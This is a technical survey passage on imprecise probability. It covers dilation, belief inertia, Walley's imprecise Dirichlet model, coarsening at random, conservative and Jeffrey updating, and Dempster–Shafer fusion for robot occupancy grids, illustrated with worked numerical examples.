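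Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, finds Joyce's reply unconvincing, because precise beliefs can differ in the same way without making reflection inapplicable. In his example, Mark cannot remember whether Amanda came to his party. Tomorrow a friend will tell him either that Amanda came if and only if Becky did, or that Amanda came if and only if Carl did. Suppose either message would leave him 50% confident that Amanda came. The two later belief states differ, since one links Amanda to Becky and the other links her to Carl, yet Mark should clearly be 50% confident now. Topey also argues that the reply commits Joyce to treating the initial belief in X as different from the initial belief in "not X", although you are equally ignorant about both.

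That second consequence seems tolerable. X and "not X" have the same interval, but the two beliefs still differ within the set, because every distribution that gives X a probability of 0.9 gives "not X" 0.1. The party example is harder to dismiss, but it depends on both messages leading to one number. With sets, applying reflection requires averaging two intervals. The obvious way is to average within each distribution, which gives 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that the interval for heads doesn't adequately summarize what you believe about heads.

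Another reply concerns the feeling that the painted side is irrelevant to how the coin landed. Pedersen and Wheeler (2014), in *Demystifying Dilation*, point out that knowing two events to be independent is enough to prevent one from dilating the other, because conditioning on one then leaves the probability of the other unchanged under every distribution in the set. In White's example, heads and "X faces up" are independent only under the distribution with x = 1/2. Someone who judges the painted side irrelevant is therefore committed to x = 1/2 and should remove every other distribution from the set, which keeps the probability of heads at 1/2.

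Pedersen and Wheeler also tried to characterise dilation in general by how far events depart from independence. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that several of these general results were false. Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, acknowledged an extreme counterexample to one result and made a small repair to that result. The point about known independence does not depend on the disputed results.

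### Other rules and restrictions

Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation* examines two ways to avoid dilation: forbidding the credal sets that dilate, and changing the updating rule. In the wiring example, forbidding those sets would require the engineers to claim knowledge of the installer that they do not have. An interval of [0.6, 0.8] for correct wiring, for instance, would not cause dilation, but their evidence does not support it.

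Changing the rule can produce the opposite fault. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, consider a fair coin and a fight between a boxer and a wrestler, about whom nothing is known. You then learn that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. The generalised Bayes rule dilates the probability of heads to [0, 1] and leaves the boxer's chance of winning at [0, 1]. Dempster's rule, from the theory of belief functions, keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 but also moves the boxer's chance of winning to exactly 1/2. It would do the same if you had learned that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer lost. Gong and Meng call this contraction. It is at least as odd as dilation, because learning that the fight is linked to a coin toss has apparently given you an exact probability for the fight.

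The generalised Bayes rule cannot contract in this way. *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics* (Martin, 2022), a set of lecture slides, gives a short proof. Under the distribution that gives an event its lowest prior probability, the event's posterior probabilities must average to that prior, so they cannot all be higher. The same argument applies at the upper end. But the rule is cautious, as its interval always contains the one from Dempster's rule.

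In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng conclude that updating an imprecise model takes judgment, and that no rule can be applied automatically. They also say that choosing a rule means assuming something about how the missing information came to be missing. In the painted coin example, the missing information is whether X is true, and your friend used it to label the coin, so it seems right that your ignorance about X should affect how you read the label.

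*Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (2025) generalises conditioning to a wide class of models and finds that it violates two standard postulates of belief revision. Roughly, these say that new information consistent with your beliefs should not make you give any of them up. Dilation violates this requirement when it makes you give up the judgment that heads has a probability of 1/2. The paper leaves open whether to abandon the postulates or the conditioning rule. Dilation also partly undermines I. J. Good's 1967 result that free information has positive expected value.

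Dilation does not necessarily move opinions further apart overall. Bayesians often defend their priors by showing that people who start with different ones come to agree as evidence accumulates, which they call merging of opinions. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* shows that dilation is independent of the opposite of merging, although some authors had treated the two as the same. In the painted coin example, dilation occurs without this opposite. Results on merging measure disagreement by the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Before the toss this gap was already 1, because some distributions gave X a probability of 0 and others a probability of 1. The toss makes the distributions disagree about heads as well, but it does not increase the largest gap.

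### Belief inertia

The generalised Bayes rule has a more serious problem for a robot that starts with no information. Suppose its credal set contains every prior for "open" from 0 to 1, and the sensor with exact rates reports "open". A prior of x becomes

0.8x / (0.8x + 0.1(1 − x))

This is 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1. The formula has no jumps in between, so the posteriors again fill the whole interval from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this failure to learn "belief inertia".

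More readings do not narrow the set. Ten "open" reports favour an open door by 8¹⁰ to one, or about a billion to one. They raise a prior of one in a billion to about 0.52, but a prior of one in a trillion only to about 0.001, and the set contains even smaller priors. The set narrows only if the evidence is impossible under one of the hypotheses, for instance if a closed door could never produce an "open" report. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) studies fixed points of repeated updating, which are credal sets that an update leaves unchanged. The vacuous set is one of them when the evidence is possible whether the door is open or closed.

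Walley accepted this result. He regarded complete ignorance as a trivial state that calls for a trivial model, and recommended near-vacuous priors for practical work. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that a vacuous prior is never a legitimate state of belief. Martin finds it hard to believe that observations can teach us nothing, and suspects that the generalised Bayes rule is too conservative. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes adding layers of imprecise probability to deal with inertia and dilation, although its solution to dilation depends partly on a conjecture.

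A nearly vacuous prior does narrow with evidence. Three "open" reports move the door's interval from [0.01, 0.99] to [0.84, 1.00], but from [0.001, 0.999] only to [0.34, 1.00]. Both priors seem like reasonable ways to express near-total ignorance, yet they could easily lead the robot to different actions.

### Learning from ten grasps

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model applies near-vacuous priors to counts. For example, it can estimate how likely a robot is to pick up a new kind of cup on its next attempt after succeeding in eight of ten.

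A Bayesian usually starts with a beta distribution, a second-order distribution over the unknown success rate. Two numbers describe it in Walley's notation. The first, t, is the initial probability of success. The second, s, is the number of imaginary trials that this initial opinion counts for. After k successes in n real trials, the probability of success on the next one is

(k + s × t) / (n + s)

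A uniform prior over the success rate corresponds to s = 2 and t = 1/2, which gives (8 + 1) / 12 = 0.75.

The imprecise model fixes s but lets t take every value between 0 and 1. Its lower probability is k / (n + s) and its upper probability is (k + s) / (n + s). With s = 2, these are 8/12 and 10/12, so the interval is [0.67, 0.83].

Before the first grasp, the interval for success is [0, 1], which represents ignorance about the next attempt. The model can still learn because its set excludes priors that data cannot change. A fully vacuous set would include a distribution that puts all its probability on a success rate of 0.1, and no run of successes could change that distribution. In Walley's set, every prior carries the weight of only two trials, even the one with the lowest expected success rate. After n grasps, the width of the interval is s / (n + s), where s = 2 is the weight of the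 prior. The width falls from 0.17 after ten grasps to 0.02 after a hundred.

The model's interval for success also doesn't depend on how the failures are categorized. A Bayesian who starts with an even spread over two outcomes, success and failure, gets 0.75 for success. If the engineers divide the two failures into one slip and one miss, an even spread over the three outcomes gives 9/13, or 0.69, although the robot succeeded just as often. The imprecise model gives [0.67, 0.83] in both cases.

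It does not give the engineers a value for s. The most common values are 1 and 2, and s = 1 would give the interval [0.73, 0.82].

### How robust are the bounds?

Walley argued that conclusions from imprecise models are "automatically robust" because they do not depend on arbitrary assumptions. Cattaneo disputes this in *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods* (2013). A method is robust if small changes in its assumptions make little difference to its conclusions, and an imprecise model also has assumptions, including its endpoints.

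His main example uses the imprecise Dirichlet model after six successes in seven trials. You must take one side of a bet on the next trial. Betting on success wins 1 if it succeeds and loses 4 if it fails, and betting on failure does the reverse, so success is the better side if its probability exceeds 0.8. With s = 1 the interval is [0.75, 0.875], and with s = 2 it is [0.67, 0.89]. If you choose the bet whose lowest expected value is higher, you bet on success when s = 1 and on failure when s = 2:

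| | Lowest expected value, betting on success | Lowest expected value, betting on failure |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | −0.25 | −0.375 |
| s = 2 | −0.67 | −0.44 |

Precise priors with t = 1/2 and the same two values of s give the same reversal, with probabilities of 0.81 and 0.78, so the imprecise model is no more robust than the precise one here.

A program that may decline to choose does somewhat better. For both values of s, the interval includes 0.8, so neither bet is better under every distribution. With s = 1/3, the whole interval lies above 0.8, and betting on success is the clear choice. A larger s only widens the interval, so changing s can turn a clear choice into an open one but cannot reverse it. Cattaneo points out that methods based on precise models can also decline to choose, for example by checking whether a Bayesian's range of credible success rates includes 0.8. He thinks that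 comparisons of imprecise and Bayesian methods often credit the imprecise model with a gain that comes from being allowed to abstain. He accepts that imprecise models are useful for testing how sensitive a Bayesian conclusion is to its prior.

A small change in the original bounds can also cause a large change in the updated ones. Suppose a shelf holds one, two or three boxes, and the robot has only a lower bound on the expected number. It then learns that the number is not two. If the bound was 2.01, the lowest expected number is still 2.01, but if it was 1.99, the lowest expected number drops to 1. A bound of 1.99 allows a distribution with probability 0.99 on two boxes and 0.01 on one, which makes one box certain once two is ruled out. A bound of 2.01 excludes any such distribution because it requires three boxes to be more probable than one.

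Cattaneo's *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities* applies the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1 to nine trials with seven reported successes. If the reports are always right, the lower probability of success on the next trial is 0.7. If each report has any chance of being wrong, however small, the lower probability is 0. With a misreport rate of one in a thousand, seven false successes are extremely improbable, but the set contains priors under which even one real success is less probable than that. Under those priors, all seven reported successes are most likely misreports. By the same reasoning, the upper probability rises to 1. A robot's camera that occasionally misjudges whether the gripper is holding a cup would likewise widen the earlier interval from [0.67, 0.83] to [0, 1].

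Cattaneo proves that the usual updating rules are continuous when the lower probability of the evidence is above 0, but can jump when it is 0. Edalat and colleagues establish continuity for conditioning credal sets under a similar condition, that every distribution in the set gives the evidence a positive probability. Meeting the condition does not guarantee a useful answer. With a misreport rate of one in a thousand, the nine reports satisfy it, but the interval is still [0, 1].

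He fixes this by discarding any distribution that gave the evidence less than a fraction α of the highest probability any distribution gave it, then updating the rest. With α = 0.01, the lower probability in the nine trials is about 0.701 with perfect reports, 0.704 with a misreport rate of 1% and 0.727 with a rate of 10%. The method removes the jump and even lets a program learn from a vacuous prior.

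The new rule loses some of the coherence between beliefs before and after updating, and its results can depend on how a program groups the evidence. For example, with exact rates for the door sensor, a vacuous prior and α = 0.1, a single "open" report has a probability between 0.1 and 0.8. The lowest value is more than a tenth of the highest, so the rule discards nothing and the interval stays at [0, 1]. Processing a second report separately also leaves the interval unchanged. If the program processes both reports together, their joint probability ranges from 0.01 to 0.64, the rule discards the lowest priors, and the interval becomes [0.86, 1]. Robots usually process readings one at a time as they arrive. To get consistent results, Cattaneo proposes storing with each distribution how well it has predicted the evidence so far, which brings back the weights that credal sets were meant to avoid.

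## Updating on observations that are sets

The partly blocked camera gave the robot a set, {open, ajar}, without the likelihoods that Bayes' rule needs. Glenn Shafer showed in 1985 that correct updating depends on the protocol, the process that turns the true state into a report. Naive conditioning is a shortcut that deletes "closed" and rescales the other two states' probabilities to sum to 1. It gives wrong probabilities if the camera produces such an image more often when the door is ajar than when it is open, because the image is then also evidence for "ajar".

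### A search with an informant

A robot is looking for a tool that is equally likely to be in room A, B or C, and is about to search A. It asks a technician who knows where the tool is. She never rules out either A or the room that holds the tool. She says "not B".

If the tool is in C, she had to say this. If it is in A, she could have said either "not B" or "not C". Let q be the probability that she says "not B" in that case. Then

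P(A, given "not B") = (1/3 × q) / (1/3 × q + 1/3 × 1) = q / (1 + q)

The same reasoning for "not C" gives (1 − q) / (2 − q).

| q | P(A) after "not B" | P(A) after "not C" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Naive conditioning gives 1/2 after either report, so it is wrong for at least one of them whatever q is. This is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host opens a door the contestant did not pick and reveals a goat. The usual answer of 1/3 assumes that q is 1/2, which some versions of the puzzle leave out.

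If the robot knows nothing about q, the probability of A goes from exactly 1/3 to the interval [0, 1/2] after either report, a case of dilation. In *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, de Cooman and Zaffalon argue that the contestant should then remain undecided, because the two remaining doors are equally good when q is 1. They add that any bonus for switching, however small, would make switching the better choice. Even without a bonus, the robot should go to C, because no value of q makes A the better room.

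Now suppose the technician may also say nothing. She is then no longer certain to say "not B" when the tool is in C. If she says it with probability a when the tool is in A and c when it is in C, the posterior for A is a / (a + c), which can take any value from 0 to 1. The robot can still exclude B, but its beliefs about A and C are vacuous.

Even with a strong prior of 0.98 for A and 0.01 for each other room, the interval for A would be [0, 1], because the technician might almost never say "not B" when the tool is in A. De Cooman and Zaffalon prove that the prior has no effect whenever no state makes the report certain and every state in the reported set was possible beforehand.

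### Coarsening at random

Naive conditioning is correct if the report is equally probable in every state it does not rule out. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random (CAR), and its version for missing values "missing at random". For example, if the camera produces its ambiguous image 20% of the time when the door is open and 20% of the time when it is ajar, the two likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule.

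Grünwald and Halpern show in *Updating Probabilities* that, when the true state always lies in the reported set, CAR is guaranteed to hold for every report a robot might receive only if the possible reports never overlap. A voltmeter that rounds up to the next millivolt meets this requirement, because each voltage produces exactly one reading. Reports from a sonar with an error of up to 5 cm do overlap, because a wall at 2.00 m could produce many different readings.

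CAR is practically impossible with two overlapping reports. The technician's reports correspond to the sets {A, C} and {A, B}, which overlap in A. When the tool is in C she must report {A, C}, so under CAR she must also report {A, C} with probability 1 when it is in A. Likewise, she must report {A, B} when the tool is in B, so under CAR she must also report {A, B} with probability 1 when it is in A. She cannot do both. Grünwald and Halpern show that two such reports can satisfy CAR only if the overlap has probability 0 or 1.

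*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives a similar example with a die. The player learns only that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If the result is 3 or 4, a fair coin decides which set the player is told. When the player is told {1, 2, 3, 4}, the probability of a 3 or 4 is 1/3, but naive conditioning gives 1/2. No way of choosing between the two sets satisfies CAR, so the paper proposes other update rules for such cases.

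The search problem changes if the technician may also rule out A. Three reports are then possible, and CAR holds if she chooses between the two empty rooms with equal probability. In that case, naive conditioning correctly gives A a probability of 1/2 after "not B", but it fails again if she has any preference between the rooms.

Engineers can sometimes design a robot so that CAR holds. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's procedures, a sensor is chosen at random, without regard to the state of the world, and each sensor sorts the states into sets that do not overlap. A robot that alternates between a coarse and a fine sensor on a fixed schedule also chooses without regard to the state, but one that switches to the coarse sensor when the fine one gives a confusing result may not.

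*Handling Missingness and Censoring in Dirichlet Models* (2026) distinguishes CAR from a stricter condition, coarsening completely at random, under which the loss of detail is independent of the true values. A loose cable that drops one reading in ten meets the stricter condition. A rangefinder that gives exact distances up to 5 m and otherwise reports only "more than 5 m" satisfies CAR but not the stricter condition. If engineers delete incomplete records before estimating typical distances, removing the readings lost to the cable does not bias the estimate, but removing the "more than 5 m" readings makes it too low.

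Incomplete data alone cannot show whether CAR holds. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins that any pattern of report frequencies is compatible with some process that satisfies CAR. However, that process may have to give probability 0 to states that the engineers consider possible, as it would in the technician's case.

### The conservative updating rule

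De Cooman and Zaffalon propose a rule for incomplete observations when nothing is known about how they arise. The program fills in the missing values in every possible way, calculates the posterior for each completion, and keeps the lowest and highest results:

lower probability of a class = the smallest P(class, given the observed and filled-in values)

Their derivation has four steps:

1. The prior assigns probabilities to the classes and to every complete set of readings.
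2. Each complete set of readings could lead to several reports, with different values missing. The model allows every probability distribution over those reports.
3. The joint model is the largest credal set that agrees with the first two steps.
4. The program applies the generalised Bayes rule to this set, leaving out any member that gives the actual report a probability of 0.

Coherence justifies most of this argument, but not the exclusion in step 4. Because the report has a lower probability of 0, coherence alone would also permit a completely vacuous answer. The exclusion is an extra principle, which seems reasonable because the report refutes any distribution that gave it probability 0.

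With exact rates, the door sensor moved the probability of "open" from 0.45 to either 0.87 or 0.15, depending on the reading. If the reading is missing, naive conditioning leaves the probability at 0.45, while the conservative rule gives the interval [0.15, 0.87]. A classifier that uses the conservative rule drops a class only if some other class is more probable than it under every way of filling in the missing data, so here it returns both "open" and "closed".

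The classifier can sometimes decide despite a missing reading. If one sensor reports "open" and the reading of a second, independent sensor of the same type is missing, the interval for the probability of "open" is [0.59, 0.98]. "Open" is more probable under both completions, so the classifier returns only "open". With two missing readings, the interval widens to [0.24, 1.00] and the classifier is undecided again. Adding sensors that often fail can therefore make this robot less decisive, even if the first sensor's reading stays the same.

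De Cooman and Zaffalon test the rule on a standard medical example that links lung cancer to smoking, tuberculosis, bronchitis and other variables. The patient smokes and has an abnormal X-ray, and the other values are missing. Naive updating gives cancer a probability of 0.646. The conservative interval runs from 0.1 to about 0.94 (the paper prints 0.934, but its own odds of 686 to 45 give 0.938). The lower end is the case where the patient has tuberculosis, which explains the X-ray and leaves cancer improbable. If the patient is instead breathless with neither tuberculosis nor bronchitis, cancer is about 15 times as probable as its absence, which gives the upper end. The program therefore returns both cancer and no cancer as possible diagnoses. It could exclude cancer if the data also showed that the patient has tuberculosis.

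A doctor can use such a wide interval to decide which test to order, but the interval may overstate how much is unknown. If the clinic never tests anyone for bronchitis, the result is missing for reasons unrelated to the patient. De Cooman and Zaffalon accept that their rule is much too weak for a value that is always missing, and that the program should average over that value in the ordinary way. Likewise, a robot without a thermal camera should not consider every temperature that such a camera might have reported.

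The rule can also be too narrow. It assumes that a missing value provides no information about the class beyond what the value itself would have provided. Suppose the door sensor works by echo and returns nothing on 40% of attempts when the door is open, because there is nothing in the doorway to reflect the sound, but on only 2% when it is closed. A blank reading then raises the probability of "open" from 0.45 to

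0.45 × 0.4 / (0.45 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.02) ≈ 0.94

This is outside the "conservative" interval of [0.15, 0.87]. De Cooman and Zaffalon's remedy is to treat the blank as a separate reading with its own likelihoods. The engineers have to notice the problem first, since it cannot be detected from incomplete data.

### Evidence that comes as a probability

A report can also be a probability. An image-recognition program might report that a cup is in the kitchen with probability 0.7 and in the office with probability 0.3. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such evidence in the 1960s. It adopts the new probabilities for the two rooms and leaves everything conditional on the room unchanged. The new probability that the cup is on a table is therefore

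P(table, given kitchen) × 0.7 + P(table, given office) × 0.3

*Utilization of domain knowledge to improve POMDP belief estimation* (2023) uses the rule to revise an agent's beliefs about a state it can only partly observe.

Tabia, in *Updating Probability Intervals with Uncertain Inputs*, extended Jeffrey's rule in 2022 to cases where both the old beliefs and the new evidence are intervals. The method applies the rule to every combination of a distribution from the old credal set and a distribution from the new one. Here is Tabia's worked example, with the cup added:

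| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen table | [0.50, 0.70] | [0.47, 0.75] |
| Kitchen shelf | [0.05, 0.25] | [0.05, 0.27] |
| Office table | 0.10 | [0.08, 0.12] |
| Office shelf | 0.15 | [0.12, 0.18] |

The robot starts with a probability of exactly 0.75 for the kitchen, and the new evidence puts it between 0.7 and 0.8. The interval for "on a table", in either room, widens from [0.60, 0.80] to [0.59, 0.83]. The robot becomes less certain because the rule replaces an exact figure with a range that contains it. This makes sense if the new source is more trustworthy, as in Tabia's other example, where a large opinion poll corrects a small one. Otherwise the robot should keep the 0.75.

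To save work, Tabia updates only the corners of the credal sets. This gives correct bounds for single places, but the bounds can be wrong for events that combine places. Suppose one corner puts the cup on the kitchen table with probability 0.8 and on the office shelf with probability 0.2, and the other puts it on the office table with probability 0.8 and on the kitchen shelf with probability 0.2. New evidence gives each room a probability of 0.5. After the update, both corners give "on a table" a probability of 0.5. But the average of the original corners also belongs to the credal set, because the set is convex. This average already gives each room 0.5, so the update leaves it unchanged, and it gives "on a table" a probability of 0.8.

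Intervals over n states can produce up to n! corners, or about 3.6 million for ten states, which can be too many to work with. Tabia therefore also offers two versions that work directly on the interval bounds, using Dempster's rule and a related rule called geometric conditioning.

The result of Jeffrey's rule depends on the order of the evidence. If one camera gives "open" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, the robot ends up with whichever figure arrived last. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) notes that methods based on likelihoods avoid this. If each camera started from even odds, their figures correspond to likelihood ratios of 9 and 1.5. If the robot also starts from even odds and the cameras' errors are independent, it can multiply these ratios to get a probability of 0.93 in either order. Likelihoods suit a source that reports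 only on its own new evidence, while Jeffrey's rule is appropriate when the source's figure already takes earlier evidence into account.

Whether Jeffrey's rule is valid also depends on how the report came about. Grünwald and Halpern show that it needs an even stricter condition than CAR, namely that within each room, the report is equally probable wherever the cup is. A camera that detects cups better on tables than on shelves might report "kitchen, 0.7" mostly when the cup is on the kitchen table. The report is then evidence for the table over the shelf, but the rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

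### When to model the reporting

Engineers should model the reporting process when they can observe it alongside the truth. They cannot test CAR using field data with gaps, but they can test it in trials by putting the robot in front of doors they know to be open or closed and counting the blank readings. If they can test a sensor this way in an afternoon, they don't need to treat its reporting process as unknown.

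If the trials give only rough rates, the robot can use those. Suppose a blank reading is at most three times as probable in one state of the door as in the other. With a prior of 0.45, the probability of "open" after a blank is then between 0.21 and 0.71. This assumption is much weaker than CAR, which would fix the probability at 0.45, but much more informative than allowing any blank rates, which gives a vacuous answer. Grünwald and Halpern also mention a Bayesian method that puts a prior on how far the process departs from CAR.

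People's reports often need a model too, because people round. "2.13 metres" must be a careful measurement, but "two metres" could also be a guess to the nearest metre. *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (2026) treats the level of rounding as a second hidden variable beside the true value, so each answer narrows down both.

Graded words such as "near" almost always violate coarsening at random (CAR). A speaker is more likely to call a cup near at 30 cm than at 1.5 m, so the word is stronger evidence for some distances than for others, even among those it allows. *Non-ignorable fuzziness in granular counts* (2026) proves a version of this for reports that use membership functions, and concludes that the measurement and the reporting need to be modelled jointly.

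Staying agnostic makes more sense when the informant is a stranger, or when the robot has moved to a building where nobody has tested its sensors. The wide interval may not affect the decision, since the robot searching for the tool should go to C whatever the technician's habits are. When it does, the robot may benefit from asking a question whose possible answers do not overlap. If it asks "Is the tool in A?" and the technician always answers truthfully, the answers correspond to {A} and {B, C}, so naive conditioning is correct and the robot does not need to know q.

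## Belief functions and the fusion of sensor readings

A belief function divides a total weight of 1 into masses and assigns them to sets of possibilities, whereas a probability distribution assigns weight only to single possibilities. If a camera reading shows that a door is either open or ajar, a program can assign mass to the set {open, ajar} without dividing it between the two states. Arthur Dempster published the mathematics in 1967 and Glenn Shafer turned it into a theory of evidence in 1976, so many authors call the approach Dempster–Shafer theory. It is common in robotic map-making, where a program has to combine thousands of noisy readings.

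The usual map is an occupancy grid, which divides the floor into square cells, often 10 cm wide, and records an estimate of whether each one is occupied. A lidar measures distances with laser beams. A beam that stops in a cell suggests that the cell is occupied, and a beam that passes through suggests that it is free.

### The Bayesian grid

A Bayesian grid stores one number per cell, the log-odds:

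L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the cell is occupied, so L is 0 when p is 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on the reading. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition:

new L = old L + log-odds of the reading

A reading that raises an unseen cell's probability of being occupied from 0.5 to 0.7 adds ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, to the cell's log-odds. Two such readings with independent errors bring the log-odds to 1.69, a probability of 0.84. An equally strong reading for "free" subtracts 0.85, so one reading of each kind leaves the probability at 0.5.

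A cell that no beam has reached is also at 0.5. A robot deciding where to explore should treat the two cells differently, but it cannot distinguish them using L alone.

### Masses for one cell

A belief function for the same cell has three masses: one on "occupied", one on "free" and one on the set of both, which means "unknown". The belief in an event is the total mass of the sets that lie inside it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap it. For "occupied", these are:

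- belief = mass on "occupied"
- plausibility = mass on "occupied" + mass on "unknown"

Belief and plausibility are the lower and upper probabilities of a credal set, which contains every distribution that results from dividing the unknown mass between the two states.

A program can turn masses into a single probability, called the pignistic probability, by dividing the unknown mass equally between "occupied" and "empty". Conversely, a reading that gives "occupied" a probability of 0.7 becomes a mass of 0.4 on "occupied" and 0.6 on "unknown", since 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7.

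Dempster's rule combines two independent readings in three steps:

1. Multiply each mass from one reading by each mass from the other, and assign the product to the states that the two sets have in common.
2. Add up the products for pairs with nothing in common, such as "occupied" and "free". This total is the conflict, K.
3. Discard the conflict and divide everything else by 1 − K, so that the masses again add up to 1.

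If both readings are "occupied", the unknown mass is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the remaining 0.64 goes to "occupied". The readings do not conflict, and the pignistic probability of "occupied" is 0.64 + 0.36/2 = 0.82. If one reading is "occupied" and the other is "free", the conflict is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. "Occupied" and "free" each get 0.24 / 0.84, or about 0.29, and the unknown mass is 0.36 / 0.84, or about 0.43.

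| Readings | Bayes | Masses: occupied, free, unknown | Pignistic probability | Belief to plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | [0, 1] |
| one "occupied" | 0.70 | 0.40, 0, 0.60 | 0.70 | [0.40, 1] |
| two "occupied" | 0.84 | 0.64, 0, 0.36 | 0.82 | [0.64, 1] |
| one each way | 0.50 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 | 0.50 | [0.29, 0.71] |
| five each way | 0.50 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | 0.50 | [0.48, 0.52] |

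Three of these rows have a probability of 0.5 under either method, but their masses differ. The unseen cell has all its mass on "unknown", while the cell with ten readings has almost no mass on "unknown" and equal masses on the two states.

Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describes this as one extra degree of freedom. Logistic regression, a standard classifier that adds up weighted features to get log-odds, contains hidden masses of the same kind. Its output probability does not distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. The training data do not determine these masses, because many ways of dividing the evidence for and against give the same probability. Denœux therefore chooses the least informative masses that fit.

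### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, objected in 1979 to the step that discards the conflict. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) sets out his best-known example. One doctor assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow, and the product of its two masses is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict K is 0.9999, so dividing by 1 − K raises the tumour's mass to 1, even though both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

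Bayesian updating has the same problem with these inputs. All the masses here are on single diseases, so Dempster's rule multiplies two probability distributions and rescales the result. A Bayesian with an even prior who treated the doctors' figures as exact and independent would also become certain of a tumour. The problem comes from the zeros, because each doctor has ruled out the other's main diagnosis.

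*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) explains that Dempster's rule assumes fully reliable sources, and describes discounting as a remedy. Discounting moves part of each source's mass to "unknown" before the combination. Moving only 1% of each doctor's mass lowers the tumour's combined mass from 1 to about 0.015 and gives meningitis and concussion about 0.49 each. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects to discounting as an ad hoc repair made after a bad result. The warning is fair, and for a sensor the discount can be set beforehand from measured error rates.

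Rolf Haenni defended Dempster's rule by changing the model in Zadeh's example. The R Project's *Zadeh Example* works through a version in which the tumour ends with a plausibility of only 0.019, compared with 0.99 for each of the other diseases. *DSmT*, a paper that promotes a rival theory, replies that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original one open. Both sides seem right, because the original inputs do give the strange answer, but a careful modeller would not use them.

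Ronald Yager's 1987 rule adds the conflict to the unknown mass instead of rescaling. The doctors' combined opinion is then 0.0001 for a tumour and 0.9999 for "unknown", which no longer shows that both thought a tumour unlikely. For a grid cell with one reading each way, Yager's rule gives 0.24 for "occupied", 0.24 for "empty" and 0.52 for "unknown", so the interval is [0.24, 0.76].

Yager's result also depends on the order of the readings. Two readings of "occupied" followed by one of "free" give a pignistic probability of 0.62, but the result is 0.65 if the "free" reading comes second. Dempster's rule gives 0.66 in any order, and Bayes gives 0.70.

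*Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping* (Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein, 2020) uses both rules in one map for a car with radar. A neural network predicts whether cells are occupied, even far from any radar echo, and Yager's rule adds these predictions to the map. If later predictions contradict a wrong one, its mass gradually returns to "unknown". Dempster's rule adds the direct radar measurements. Under this rule the unknown mass never rises, so a confirmed cell stays confirmed.

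The main difficulty for Bauer and colleagues was dependence between readings. The network's successive estimates use nearly the same radar data, and combining them as if they were independent turned a small bias towards "occupied" into confident errors in hidden areas. They scored each map by its overlap with a lidar map, as a percentage of the area that either map covers. Discounting the repeated information raised the score from 62% to 72% for free space and from 11% to 46% for unknown space. A map from direct radar measurements alone scored 77% for free space and 64% for unknown space. Adding log-odds also assumes independence, so it would have needed a similar correction.

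### Conditioning on a report

Dempster's rule can also update beliefs on a definite report, which is represented as a mass function with all its mass on one set. For an event A and a report B, the upper probability of A given B is then the highest P(A and B) divided by the highest P(B). These two maxima can come from different members of the credal set, whereas the generalised Bayes rule updates each member separately.

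The robot's search for a tool in three equally likely rooms shows the effect. Suppose the technician again says "not B". The probability that she says this and the tool is in A is at most 1/3, and the probability that she says it at all is at most 2/3. Dividing the first bound by the second gives A an upper probability of 1/2. Room C has the same upper probability, so the lower probability of A is also 1/2, whereas the generalised Bayes rule gave the interval [0, 1/2].

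"Not C" would also have raised A from 1/3 to exactly 1/2. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* shows that such a shift leads to a sure loss. Before the report, the program would sell for €40 a ticket that pays €100 if the tool is in A. After either report, it would buy an identical ticket for €45. The payouts cancel, and the program loses €5 wherever the tool is. Its update amounts to assuming that when the tool is in A, the technician always says "not B" and also always says "not C". Martin's proof that the generalised Bayes rule cannot contract also shows that the rule avoids this kind of sure loss.

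A lidar's error rates make such mistakes less likely because they specify how each reading depends on the cell. They also allow a direct comparison of Dempster's rule with ordinary Bayesian updating.

### A controlled comparison

Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, argue that earlier comparisons mixed the question of how strongly one reading should count with the question of how to combine many. Researchers had usually chosen the log-odds and the masses separately. The mapping system vinySLAM, which Krinkin co-authored, had replaced probabilities with masses and also improved its method of aligning scans, so nobody could tell which change made it more accurate.

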